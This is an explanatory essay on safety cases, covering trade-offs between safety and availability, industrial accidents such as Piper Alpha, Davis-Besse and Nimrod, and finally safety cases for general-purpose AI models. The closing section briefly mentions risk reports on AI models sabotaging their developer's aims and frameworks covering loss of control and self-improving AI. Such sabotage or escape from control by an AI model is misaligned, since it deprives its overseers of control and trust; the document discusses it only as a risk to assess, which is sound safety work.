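Neither part of that test gives the developers a way to compare the options. One candidate is the analytic hierarchy process, in which stakeholders compare the system's goals two at a time. A score of 1 means two goals matter equally, and 9 means one matters far more. If the shuttle's managers give safety a 6 against availability, safety receives six sevenths of the weight and availability one seventh.

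Despotou and Kelly object that this method records scores without reasons, so a reviewer can't tell whether a 6 came from a study of injuries or a committee's guess. They also object that it assumes the goals are independent of each other. This is false for the shuttle, because a needless stop counts against both availability and safety.

The weights also set no minimum for either goal. Suppose the managers weight the two goals equally and can choose only the sensitive or the relaxed setting. Each setting is best on one goal and worst on the other, so they get the same simple weighted score, even though the relaxed setting causes twice the permitted number of injuries.

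Despotou and Kelly prefer the Architecture Trade-off Analysis Method, which the Software Engineering Institute developed for reviewing software designs. The participants describe concrete situations and ask how each design would respond. For the shuttle, one scenario might be a child running out from behind a van when the bus is travelling at 30 km/h. At that speed the bus covers 2.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the participants can ask whether the two-stage design's gentle braking makes up for the delay. Another might be a carrier bag blowing across the road while a dozen passengers are standing. With a companion method, the participants also consider what each option costs and how much its users would gain.

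Unlike scores, scenarios give the trade-off argument reasons that a reader can dispute. But they take a lot of time. The review has nine steps and typically takes four days, according to *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020), a thesis on combining the two disciplines. The result also depends on who attends. If nobody thinks of a person in a wheelchair, whose outline the software may recognise less well, the review will miss that risk.

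A systematic search for things that can go wrong reduces that danger. *Managing the Evolution of Dependability Cases for Systems of Systems* (Despotou, 2007) extends an existing technique in which safety engineers take a function and ask what happens if it deviates from its purpose. As Johnson describes the extended method, analysts work through the system's tasks, list the deviations that could matter, trace their effects and profile what each property requires. They then use two further methods to set the limits of what is acceptable, handle the conflicts and record the reasons for each decision.

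A vehicle given the task "brake for a person ahead" may fail to brake, brake too late or brake without need. Braking without need is an availability problem because it delays passengers, a safety problem because they may fall, and a security problem because someone could deliberately halt the whole fleet with a cardboard figure. Separate availability, safety and security teams might each have found only one of these effects.

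Despotou evaluated the work through peer review, pilot studies and industrial examples. This is reasonable evidence that engineers can follow the method, but it does not show that the method makes systems safer or more available, and no comparison with systems built without it seems to exist.

### The shuttle's trade-off argument

For the shuttle, suppose that preventing a serious injury is worth £300,000 and that each needless stop costs the operator £20. The trade-off argument could then read as follows.

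1. Claims in conflict: no more than one serious injury a year, and no more than 2,000 needless stops a year.
2. Cause of the conflict: software that brakes on weaker evidence misses fewer people but stops more often for nothing.
3. Minimum level of safety: the operator will not consider any design that causes more than one serious injury a year, whatever it does for the service. This rules out the relaxed setting.
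4. Remaining options: the sensitive setting, the medium setting and the two-stage design.
5. Choice: the two-stage design.
6. Reason: it is better than the medium setting on both goals. Compared with the sensitive setting, it causes 0.02 more serious injuries a year, or one in 50 years, and avoids 3,600 needless stops a year.

The sixth line needs the most support. The extra injuries amount to £6,000 of harm a year, and the extra stops under the sensitive setting would cost £72,000. That is 12 times as much, so the operator could defend its choice even at a disproportion factor of 10. The fact that the sensitive setting breaks the limit of 2,000 stops would not justify the choice on its own, because the operator set that limit itself.

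The argument also depends on the guess that one needless stop in 20,000 injures somebody. If the true rate is higher than about one in 18,000, the two-stage design is safer and there is no compromise to justify. A small error in the guess would therefore change what the operator has to argue, and nobody can measure the rate well before the buses run. The operator should say so in the safety case and count the falls once the service starts.

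The medium setting shows a weakness in the rule that the benefit should exceed the loss. If the two-stage design did not exist, moving from the sensitive to the medium setting would add £45,000 of harm a year and save £60,000 in needless stops. Despotou and Kelly's rule would allow the change, because the benefit is larger than the loss and safety still meets the minimum. ALARP would not, because the saving is only 1.3 times the added harm, which is far from grossly disproportionate. A British dutyholder who adopted dependability cases would have to apply the ALARP test in the trade-off argument to keep the protection that safety has now.

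### Railways: joint management, separate safety case

European railways manage several goals together, but their argument covers only safety. The standard EN 50126, whose current edition dates from 2017, covers reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS). It sets tasks for all four properties across twelve phases of a system's life, from the first concept to disposal. The standard warns that mismanaging a conflict between safety and availability can prevent a railway from getting a dependable system.

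EN 50129 specifies a six-part safety case for electronic signalling: a definition of the system; reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety; references to related safety cases; and a conclusion. None of these is an availability report. Signalling engineers who choose a design that sometimes stops trains without cause must still meet an availability target under EN 50126, but EN 50129 does not require them to explain in the safety case how they weighed that target against safety.

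Project teams weigh competing goals against one another during design. *Initial Industrial Experience of Misuse Cases in Trade-Off Analysis* (Alexander, 2002) describes workshops for a railway project in which participants drew a diagram of the designers' goals and the goals of hostile agents, and marked how these affected one another. Such a workshop may well reach a sound decision, but an assessor who reads only the safety case sees the chosen design and has to ask for other documents to learn what the alternatives were.

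This arrangement resembles the separate targets that process plants set for dangerous failures and false shutdowns. It also means the railway can miss an availability target without putting its safety approval in doubt.

### Safety and security: separate arguments that meet

There has been more pressure to include security in safety cases than to include availability, because an attacker can defeat a safety measure that works perfectly against accidents. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, consider a safety case incomplete and unconvincing unless it deals with the effects of security. They define safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings.

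They also find that security makes availability a concern for systems that can safely stop. Trains and power plants often shut down when something goes wrong, so an attacker can interrupt service by faking a fault. In August 2023, people in Poland broadcast the railway's emergency stop tones over an unprotected radio channel and halted about 20 trains. The brakes worked as designed, so the stops would have counted as successes in any safety case for the brakes.

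Merging the safety and security arguments has its own problems. Safety engineers estimate how often parts fail at random, but an intelligent attacker chooses the worst moment, so the probabilities of failure and attack are hard to combine. The two disciplines also work at different speeds. A security team wants to fix a vulnerability within days, while a significant change to a safety-related system may need new certification. Johnson illustrates the delay with the Aurora test of 2007, in which American researchers wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. A safety measure had made the attack possible. Six years later, only two suppliers of protective relays sold a device that guarded against it.

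Johnson therefore proposes "independent co-assurance", in which the safety and security teams keep their own methods and arguments but exchange specified information at fixed synchronisation points during the project. At one of these points, the shuttle's safety team would explain that the shuttle stops for anything shaped like a person, and the security team would reply that anyone can print such a shape. Both teams would then change their analysis. The thesis applies parts of the framework to cases including an insulin pump and European railway signalling, and a partial evaluation found "some utility" in the framework.

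Meeting points ensure that the teams learn of a conflict, but someone still has to decide which goal takes priority and record the decision. The approach is probably easier to introduce than a dependability case because the two professions do not have to agree on a common argument first.

### Ethics arguments for AI

Some researchers want the argument for an AI system to cover much more than availability and security. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) set out a template called PRAISE in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Its top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for the intended purpose and setting. They regard safety as part of ethics, since avoiding harm is an ethical concern.

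Three modules cover the system's benefits, its risks of unjustified harm and its effects on people's control over their own lives. Each produces a table of who is affected and how. A fourth module, on justice, uses the three tables to argue that the distribution is fair, and directly supports the top claim. A fifth, on transparency, supplies the information the others need.

This structure includes production explicitly. The template's example is a robo-taxi service in a city centre, which benefits passengers, residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council, among others. The operator's income is listed in one table and the pedestrians' risk in another, so a reader can see that the people who bear the risk are not the ones who receive the income.

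The trade-offs take place in the justice module, in three steps. First, the developers remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear risk without benefit, and a group that bears risk for minimal benefit must receive more benefit or some other compensation. If the developers cannot achieve this, Porter and colleagues would not deploy the system. Second, the developers check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, for example by excluding passengers with disabilities. Third, a multidisciplinary team and the people affected, or representatives they trust, adjust the design until they can all endorse the distribution without unpalatable compromises.

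Applying the first step to the shuttle shows that the two-stage design gives passengers a safer and smoother ride by putting people in the road at more risk. The earlier trade-off argument left this out. The total number of serious injuries is almost the same, at 0.42 a year with the two-stage design and 0.40 with the sensitive setting. Under the sensitive setting, half of these injuries happen to people in the road and half result from needless stops, mostly to passengers. The two-stage design doubles injuries to people in the road to 0.40 a year and cuts those from needless stops to 0.02.

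The pedestrians' representatives might ask for the sensitive setting near schools and crossings. Suppose these places make up a tenth of the route but account for half of the real emergencies, and that false detections occur evenly along the route. Under this mixed design, misses cause 0.30 injuries a year, and 760 needless stops cause another 0.04. The total of 0.34 is lower than for any of the four original designs, and the number of stops is well within the limit. The mixed design costs the operator £7,200 a year more than the two-stage design and prevents about £25,000 of harm, so ALARP would also have required it if it had been among the options considered.

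Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the template does not define how to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harm or limits on people's autonomy, and that the robo-taxi service is hypothetical. They also recognise that powerful participants could dominate the final discussion, so they recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable people and an independent party, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its purpose. It is unclear whether an ethicist paid by the operator could restrain the operator.

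A later proposal, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), gives safety a more central place. BIG stands for "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded". The argument is balanced because it treats safety alongside other ethical issues such as privacy and fairness, and integrated because it joins the social and ethical parts to the technical ones. It is grounded in established safety practice, such as demanding more evidence where the risk is greater. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, it builds on PRAISE and on two existing methods for assuring safety, one for autonomous systems and one for machine learning. Technical safety work, which engineers can carry out and review in the usual way, therefore supports the top-level ethical argument.

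### For and against a single argument

The main reason to combine the goals is that someone has to trade them off anyway. For example, an engineer has to choose how readily the shuttle brakes. If the safety case shows only that the chosen design causes 0.42 serious injuries a year against a limit of one, its readers never learn that other designs would have caused fewer. A thorough ALARP argument should already include this information, because it has to give the operator's reasons for rejecting safer options. Combining the goals therefore helps most where the rules require only that a system meet a fixed target.

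Cost is a second reason to combine the goals. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that companies do not want to pay twice for assurance, or to discover late in a project that safety and security requirements conflict and the design needs rework. The same tests and code analysis can often be used for both safety and security.

Critics can object that this makes safety one goal among several. A minimum level of safety only partly answers them. The shuttle's minimum allows up to one serious injury a year and its best design causes 0.34, so without a further rule, safety between those two levels could be traded for other goals. Gross disproportion would supply that rule. Without such a rule, a dependability case would dilute safety, and an operator who set a lenient minimum would dilute it further.

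The objection about the regulator's remit has less force against a case divided into modules. An inspector with power over safety alone can assess the safety module and check that the trade-off argument does not weaken it, without approving the availability target. But the inspector could not rule on the top claim that the system is "acceptably dependable", which suggests that the claim is of little use to a regulator.

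The hardest objection is that some goals have no common measure. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) aims to argue about ethics and the environment together with safety, and counts trade-offs between such concerns among the main challenges. There is no agreed rate for trading a pedestrian's injury against cleaner air or a passenger's privacy. The shuttle example made the comparison look easier than it is by using sums of money, £20 and £300,000.

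Some choices can be made without deciding how much of one goal to give up for another. The operator could reject the relaxed setting because it did not meet the minimum, and the medium setting because the two-stage design was better on both goals. Only the choice between the sensitive and two-stage designs required weighing the goals against each other. A trade-off argument can therefore rule out many options without that weighing, and can show where the decision becomes a value judgement. The operator still makes that judgement even if the document leaves the comparison out.

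A combined case also takes more work to maintain. Despotou and Kelly acknowledge that a change to the argument for one property can affect the arguments for all the others. If the shuttle's software changes every month, each update could require revisiting the trade-off and every module that refers to it. An operator might respond by updating less often or, more dangerously, by letting the document fall behind the software.

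The trade-off argument seems more valuable than the combined verdict. A dutyholder can add one to an ordinary safety case to show what it gave up and why, and the safety claim is still judged on its own.

### How far industry has gone

Despotou and Kelly described the dependability case as "relatively new and untested", and industry has since adopted cases for individual properties more readily than a single case that combines them. British defence projects already had to produce a separate case for reliability and maintainability under Defence Standard 00-40. European criteria for evaluating computer security required an explanation of why a system met its security level, which amounts to a security case. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines an "assurance case" that can support claims about any property. In 2015 the International Electrotechnical Commission published a guide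 to dependability cases, IEC 62741, but it mainly covers whether equipment works when users need it.

Nuclear, offshore and railway regulators still ask for safety cases, and developers of the most capable AI models have largely adopted the same definition. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that safety cases now feature in leading developers' safety policies. Their own definition also mentions only safety.

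## Production pressure after a safety case is accepted

A trade-off argument records a choice made on a particular date, but operators face the same choice on every shift. They usually see the service lost to safety measures more clearly than the harm those measures prevent. Suppose passengers are complaining about delays a year after the shuttle buses enter service. A supervisor could make the software wait 0.5 seconds before it brakes hard, instead of the 0.3 seconds in the safety case. If that halves the needless stops, from 400 a year to 200, the timetable improves within days. If it also raises serious injuries from 0.42 to 0.6 a year, that is one extra injury every five or six years on average. Until it happens, each day without an accident makes the new setting seem safe.

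### Why practice drifts

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes working practice as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes out of business. Beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will accept. Beyond the third, work is no longer safe and an accident may follow. People keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs. Because management pushes for lower costs and staff look for less effort, these variations tend to move practice towards the limit of safe operation over time. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

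Several layers of protection can make the drift harder to see. Suppose three departments each maintain one safeguard, each safeguard fails independently in one of every 100 emergencies, and an accident happens only if all three fail. One emergency in a million then becomes an accident. If each department saves money on its own safeguard because it relies on the other two, and each safeguard comes to fail in one of every ten emergencies, an accident becomes a thousand times as likely. But with one emergency a year, an accident would still happen only once in 1,000 years on average, so the departments probably won't learn from experience that the risk has risen.

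Rasmussen's main evidence comes from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. At Zeebrugge, the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable, and for the harbour, had each made decisions that contributed to the accident, and none of them could easily see how all these decisions fitted together. These cases show that drift can lead to disaster, but not how often it does, because Rasmussen does not compare these organisations with others that faced the same pressure and had no accident. The evidence from ordinary work is broader but less specific. Rasmussen cites studies in which nuclear operators modified their instructions, and notes that civil servants can go on strike by following every rule. People often depart from procedures, but many of those departures are harmless or even necessary.

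Erik Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* describes the same pressure on a single worker as an "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off" (ETTO). A technician with an hour to check nine valves that need ten minutes each has to skip some or check them all quickly. Hounsgaard (2018) lists the rules of thumb that people use to save time in this way, such as "It looks fine" and "It is not really important". People keep using these rules because they are right on most days. Hollnagel therefore objects to studying failures in isolation, since the same adjustments also explain why work usually goes well.

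Laboratory experiments support the idea of an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, because people told to work faster generally make more mistakes. The principle is harder to test as an explanation of accidents, because investigators can nearly always attribute an accident to too little thoroughness and a delay to too much. It would be more useful if it predicted which checks people will drop first. Rasmussen's model does a little better, since it implies that safeguards will decay where cost pressure is strong and lapses have no visible effect.

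### From the analysis to the control room

A safety case can resist this drift only if its assumptions become limits that people must observe. In British nuclear plants these limits are called operating rules. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, issued in May 2026, describes a "golden thread" that should run from the safety analysis to each rule. A rule can set a maximum temperature or pressure, how many pumps must be available, how many staff must be on shift, how often technicians must test a valve, or when the plant must shut down.

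One of ONR's examples is a reactor with four emergency feed pumps, which supply cooling water when the normal supply fails. Suppose the analysis shows that two pumps are enough to cool the reactor and that each pump independently fails to start once in 50 attempts. The chance of too little cooling then depends heavily on how many pumps are in working order when the emergency begins.

| Pumps available | Chance that fewer than two start | What the rule might allow |
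|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | Normal operation |
| 3 | 1 in 840 | 24 hours for maintenance, perhaps at reduced power |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | A shorter period, then a controlled shutdown |

In the control room, the rule is "four pumps available", with a time limit for each exception. The pumps must also be tested, since otherwise the operators would not know how many were available. When technicians take one pump out of service, the operators log the time, and if the pump is not back within 24 hours, they have to take the next step in the rule. ONR wants such rules to use quantities that operators can readily measure and to avoid words like "approximately". Operators under pressure to maintain production do not need to repeat the probability calculation.

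The time limits are a compromise with production, but they also have a safety purpose, because shutting down a reactor whenever a pump needs new bearings would create its own risks. ONR tells inspectors to challenge any operating rule that serves a commercial target instead of safety.

Risk can still rise at a plant that obeys the rule. According to the table, a day with three pumps carries as much risk of inadequate cooling as 38 days with four. Using the 24-hour allowance once a year raises the yearly risk by about 10 per cent, and using it every week multiplies the risk by six, even though every log entry complies. The plant therefore also needs a limit on the total time it spends with three pumps. ONR's guide provides for such rules, which keep the frequency and duration of tasks in line with what the analysis assumed.

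Setting the everyday limit far from the danger makes a breach visible while it is still harmless. ONR gives the example of a sealed glovebox for handling plutonium, in which too much material could start a chain reaction. The analysis shows that four canisters are safe but cannot show that five are. ONR would set the normal limit at one canister, install protection against having more than two, and treat four as the ultimate safety limit. If an operator puts in a second canister to save a trip, anyone can detect the breach by counting. But the limit of one applies only if the work does not require more, so production needs influence the limit from the start.

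Rasmussen would probably approve of the counting. He argues that making the boundary visible works better than relying on a large margin, because people under pressure tend to use up a margin when they cannot see what it is for.

### Piper Alpha: the platforms that kept pumping

On the evening of 6 July 1988, one of the two pumps that handled liquid separated from the gas on Piper Alpha was out of service. The day shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump stopped, the night shift faced a loss of production and started the pump that was out of service, unaware that its valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded at about 22:00.

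Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Both platforms kept producing after the explosion, and their oil flowed back towards Piper Alpha and fed the fire. Claymore's manager continued production for about an hour, although staff urged a shutdown. At about 22:20 the heat burst the gas pipeline from Tartan, and the fire became enormous. An immediate shutdown would have reduced the oil fire, but the managers had only 20 minutes in which a shutdown might have saved the gas pipeline.

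An earlier report had warned Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha and Claymore, that a fire fed by a large stock of pressurised oil or gas could destroy Piper Alpha's structure within 10 to 15 minutes. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticised the company's management as well as the managers on the neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Shutting down those two platforms would have meant losing their output and paying to restart them.

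Piper Alpha had no formal safety case, because British law did not yet require one offshore. Including the connected platforms in the scope of a safety case would have mattered a great deal, because an analysis of Piper Alpha alone could have been sound in every detail and still have assumed that the neighbouring platforms would stop pumping. Adding production as a goal would have helped less, though Occidental might then have recorded in advance that it would accept the cost of a needless shutdown whenever a connected platform was on fire. With that decision already made, Claymore's manager would not have had to weigh the cost during the emergency.

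### Davis-Besse: the postponed inspection

In August 2001 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, asked the owners of certain reactors to look for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. High-risk plants were to inspect by 31 December. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was one of them, but its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage planned for the end of March. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the NRC drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, shelved it when FirstEnergy resisted, and agreed to a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

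On 7 March, during that shutdown, FirstEnergy found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity through the lid, which was about six inches thick. Only a thin steel lining was left to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. This was much worse than cracks, and GAO (2004), the investigative arm of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear power plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Nobody was hurt, because the lining held.

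The warning signs went back several years. In 2000, plant staff showed the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid, which GAO's report reproduces. According to NIRS's account of an internal NRC message, a FirstEnergy vice-president conceded in November 2001 that there was "a high likelihood" that the plant had leaks. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

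An unscheduled outage would have cost FirstEnergy the output of a reactor of about 900 megawatts. According to the NRC's response, the agency's inspector general concluded that staff had considered this cost to the company, consistent with an official goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden". In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), accepts part of one of the inspector general's five findings and calls the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The dispute is mainly about motive. Whatever the staff's reasons, they let the plant run without good information about the reactor's lid, and CBS News reported GAO's finding that the NRC's own oversight had failed to produce that information.

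American plants do not have a safety case in the British sense, but Davis-Besse had a safety analysis report and operating limits, one of which allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor's pressure system. That limit was strict enough, but small leaks at the nozzles were hard to detect while the reactor was running, so it depended on someone inspecting the lid properly at each outage and acting on any rust they found.

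A wider scope would probably have done little good. The cost of closing the plant was already being discussed, so writing it down would have made the decision more honest but would not have revealed the cavity. Requiring FirstEnergy to show that the lid was sound before it kept running the plant would have helped more than leaving the NRC to find strong reasons for closure. Postponing the inspection protected production only briefly, because the plant later stayed closed for two years.

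### Nimrod XV230: a safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaping fuel had probably caught fire on a duct carrying very hot air. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a formal safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to passages from the review in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

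The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They had evidence to the contrary in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod while they were still working on the safety case. BAE had handed over its part of the safety case with more than 40 per cent of the hazards still open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave judged that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

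For the Nimrod fleet, availability meant having aircraft ready for missions. In his speech *Piper 25*, published by Judiciary UK, Haddon-Cave describes heavy use of the aircraft in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, funding cuts, and repeated delays to the ageing fleet's retirement. Because the aircraft was assumed to be safe, nobody had to decide openly that missions mattered more than fire safety.

Widening the scope to include availability would not have helped much, because the scope already covered a fire on board. A longer document might have made things worse, since the review complains of excessive length and of minor hazards receiving as much attention as catastrophic ones. The safety case also could not influence anyone's daily work. ONR, which reproduces the review's criticisms for its inspectors, adds that only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to the safety case,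 and that operators at the Nimrods' home base didn't know it existed.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Critics who blame the safety case format itself usually cite the Nimrod. The best known of them is Nancy Leveson, who sets out her criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest, which is a form of confirmation bias. The dutyholder's commercial interest in getting the case accepted adds to the bias. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

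Researchers who support safety cases take the criticism about confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, accepts that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, groups the bias with writing the case after the design is finished and treating the case as paperwork, two related failings that Leveson identifies.

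Defenders of safety cases have three main replies. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, relies on the regulator, whose job in Britain and Australia is to challenge the safety case rigorously. Hawkins wants the writers to stop after adding each layer of claims, look for ways those claims could be false, now or later, and deal with what they find before they continue. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend that developers search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, and record each doubt and how it was resolved so that reviewers can examine both.

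These methods would have improved the Nimrod safety case if its writers had used them honestly. But a team that believes its aircraft is safe may list easy doubts, answer them all and miss the hot duct. A regulator can also absorb the applicant's point of view. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin questioned how serious this bias was, asking why it did not affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. His example looks weaker since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking for the US regulator.

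Wilkinson's other reply is that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that whoever follows them will be safe. Davis-Besse supports this point, because people there interpreted the signs favourably even though there was no safety case to influence them. The bias seems to be a strong reason to change how people write and review safety cases, but a weaker reason to abandon them unless critics can show that the alternatives suffer from it less.

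Leveson offers the American nuclear submarine programme as such an alternative. Wilkinson thinks the comparison is poor, because one organisation runs a fairly uniform fleet of submarines, while many companies run offshore installations of very different designs. It is easier to write a detailed rulebook for the submarines than for the installations.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that the paper gives no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. But the data Wilkinson cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regulations took effect, so they cannot be used to compare accident rates before and after. Ordinary injury figures would not resolve the question either, because falls and cut fingers are a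 poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Wilkinson helped to develop the offshore regime at HSE and so is not a neutral judge.

The evidence in favour of safety cases is largely opinion. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review, written for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefit justified the cost.

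In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) judge the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak. They had little to gain from this conclusion, since they work on safety cases themselves. The main study they discuss, which NASA published in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. The three researchers found almost no research on whether the money companies spent on safety cases would have prevented more harm if spent on another safety activity.

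The accident record is only weak evidence that safety cases prevent disasters. As a rough calculation, suppose that the British offshore industry would have a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha once in 50 years without safety cases, and that safety cases halve the rate. There has been no such disaster in the 34 years since the regulations of 1992. The chance of that record is about 51 per cent if safety cases do nothing and 71 per cent if they halve the risk. Equipment and other rules have also changed over the same period, which weakens the evidence further.

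Habli, Alexander and Hawkins propose measuring the intermediate steps. In one possible study, teams working on aircraft software would produce a safety case, a table of hazards or the standard certification documents. Researchers would compare the engineers' understanding of how the software could contribute to an accident, and count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and that companies are unlikely to duplicate such work for research. They expect observational case studies to be more practical. Such studies could also record whether operators kept to the assumptions in the safety case when behind schedule.

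### Authority, challenge and review

One remedy is to let anyone who sees a danger stop the work. Since 2013, US offshore rules have required companies to give every worker this authority. But workers who have it still face production pressure. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority in 2010, and nobody used it to halt the operation that led to the blowout, which killed 11 people. A worker who stops the job visibly delays it, and can rarely prove afterwards that stopping prevented an accident. The policy is more likely to work if the conditions for stopping are in writing, as they are for the feed pumps, and if managers accept that some stops will prove needless. They could check this by counting stops. If a site with hundreds of workers has no stops in a year, it may be very safe, or its workers may be afraid to speak up.

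Independent challenge addresses the bias of the people who write the safety case. In *LC 14*, an inspection guide from January 2026, ONR expects people outside both the writing team and plant operations to assess the most important nuclear safety cases, which a nuclear safety committee then considers. The dutyholder decides how much review a case needs from the potential hazard, not the estimated risk, which is sensible because the risk estimate may itself be wrong. ONR also wants reviewers to have enough time, and staff to see the steps in the process as defences rather than obstacles, "especially when the pressure is on". The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, so a reviewer's name on the document proves little. An inspector could learn more by asking which conclusions the review changed.

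Tracking postponed maintenance and disconnected safeguards can reveal drift between reviews. Suppose a relief valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.01 a year and is tested annually. By the formula for a single sensor, its probability of failing on demand is 0.005, or once in 200 emergencies. If production delays the test by six months, the probability rises to 0.0075, or once in 133. The plant then misses a target of once in 200, even if nothing has broken. A manager who sees only "one test overdue" may not realise this, so the register should also show which claim in the safety case depends on the test.

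The same register can list every safeguard that operators have bypassed, including those they switched off because of false shutdowns, with the reason and an expiry date. ONR tells inspectors to look for "temporary" operating rules that have been in force for a long time. The total number of bypasses is also useful, because each of ten bypasses may be well justified even though the safety case assumed no more than two at once. Managers who earn a bonus for a short list can shorten it by reclassifying overdue work as next year's, so someone who is not responsible for production should approve each postponement of a safety-related test.

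Periodic review checks the whole argument against the current plant. The nuclear industry's ten-yearly review covers ageing, operating experience, staffing and changes in standards. That interval suits slow changes, such as the wear of a concrete structure or the gradual loss of experienced staff, but it is too long for many others. Investigators thought the cavity at Davis-Besse had taken at least four years to form, so it could have begun and reached the lining between two reviews. ONR lets dutyholders review individual topics at intervals that suit them, although it still expects an overall judgement every ten years. Reviewers also have to compare the documents with what people actually do, for example by adding up the hours that a plant with four feed pumps has run on three.

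## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A power station's safety case can list the ways the station will run, because it does one job. A general-purpose AI model writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions for people its developer never meets. When Buhl and colleagues adapted the safety case to such models in 2024, they therefore defined the setting mainly by who can use the model. In their sketch, anyone with a free online account has access, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The scope includes whatever users do under those arrangements.

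The safety case in the sketch applies only for a limited time and up to a limited level of model ability. A model can improve after release as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software, so Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of such gains and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This "inability argument" suits a product with no single use, because a model that cannot help design a weapon cannot do so in any conversation. The argument fails once the model gains the ability, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

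Developers have mostly published company-wide frameworks, which set rules for all their models. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case would also have to explain why a model that complies with the framework is safe enough. Risk reports are probably the closest thing to a published safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's Claude models would act against its wishes and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has since published two broader reports, in February and August 2026.

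### Which harms and which models count

The frameworks of three leading developers set the boundary as follows. The entries are based on the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer | Dangers covered | Use inside the company |
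|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Covered if the model could pose significantly more risk of sabotage or runaway research than those already assessed |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Covered for significant new agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Covered for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

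All three address extreme harm. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model gives 1,000 patients bad advice in separate conversations and ten of them die, those deaths fall outside its framework. Anthropic deals with lesser harms in its usage policy and other work, much as an offshore operator manages a dangerous stairway outside its analysis of major accidents. California's law on advanced AI sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet such legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says its document applies the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework*.

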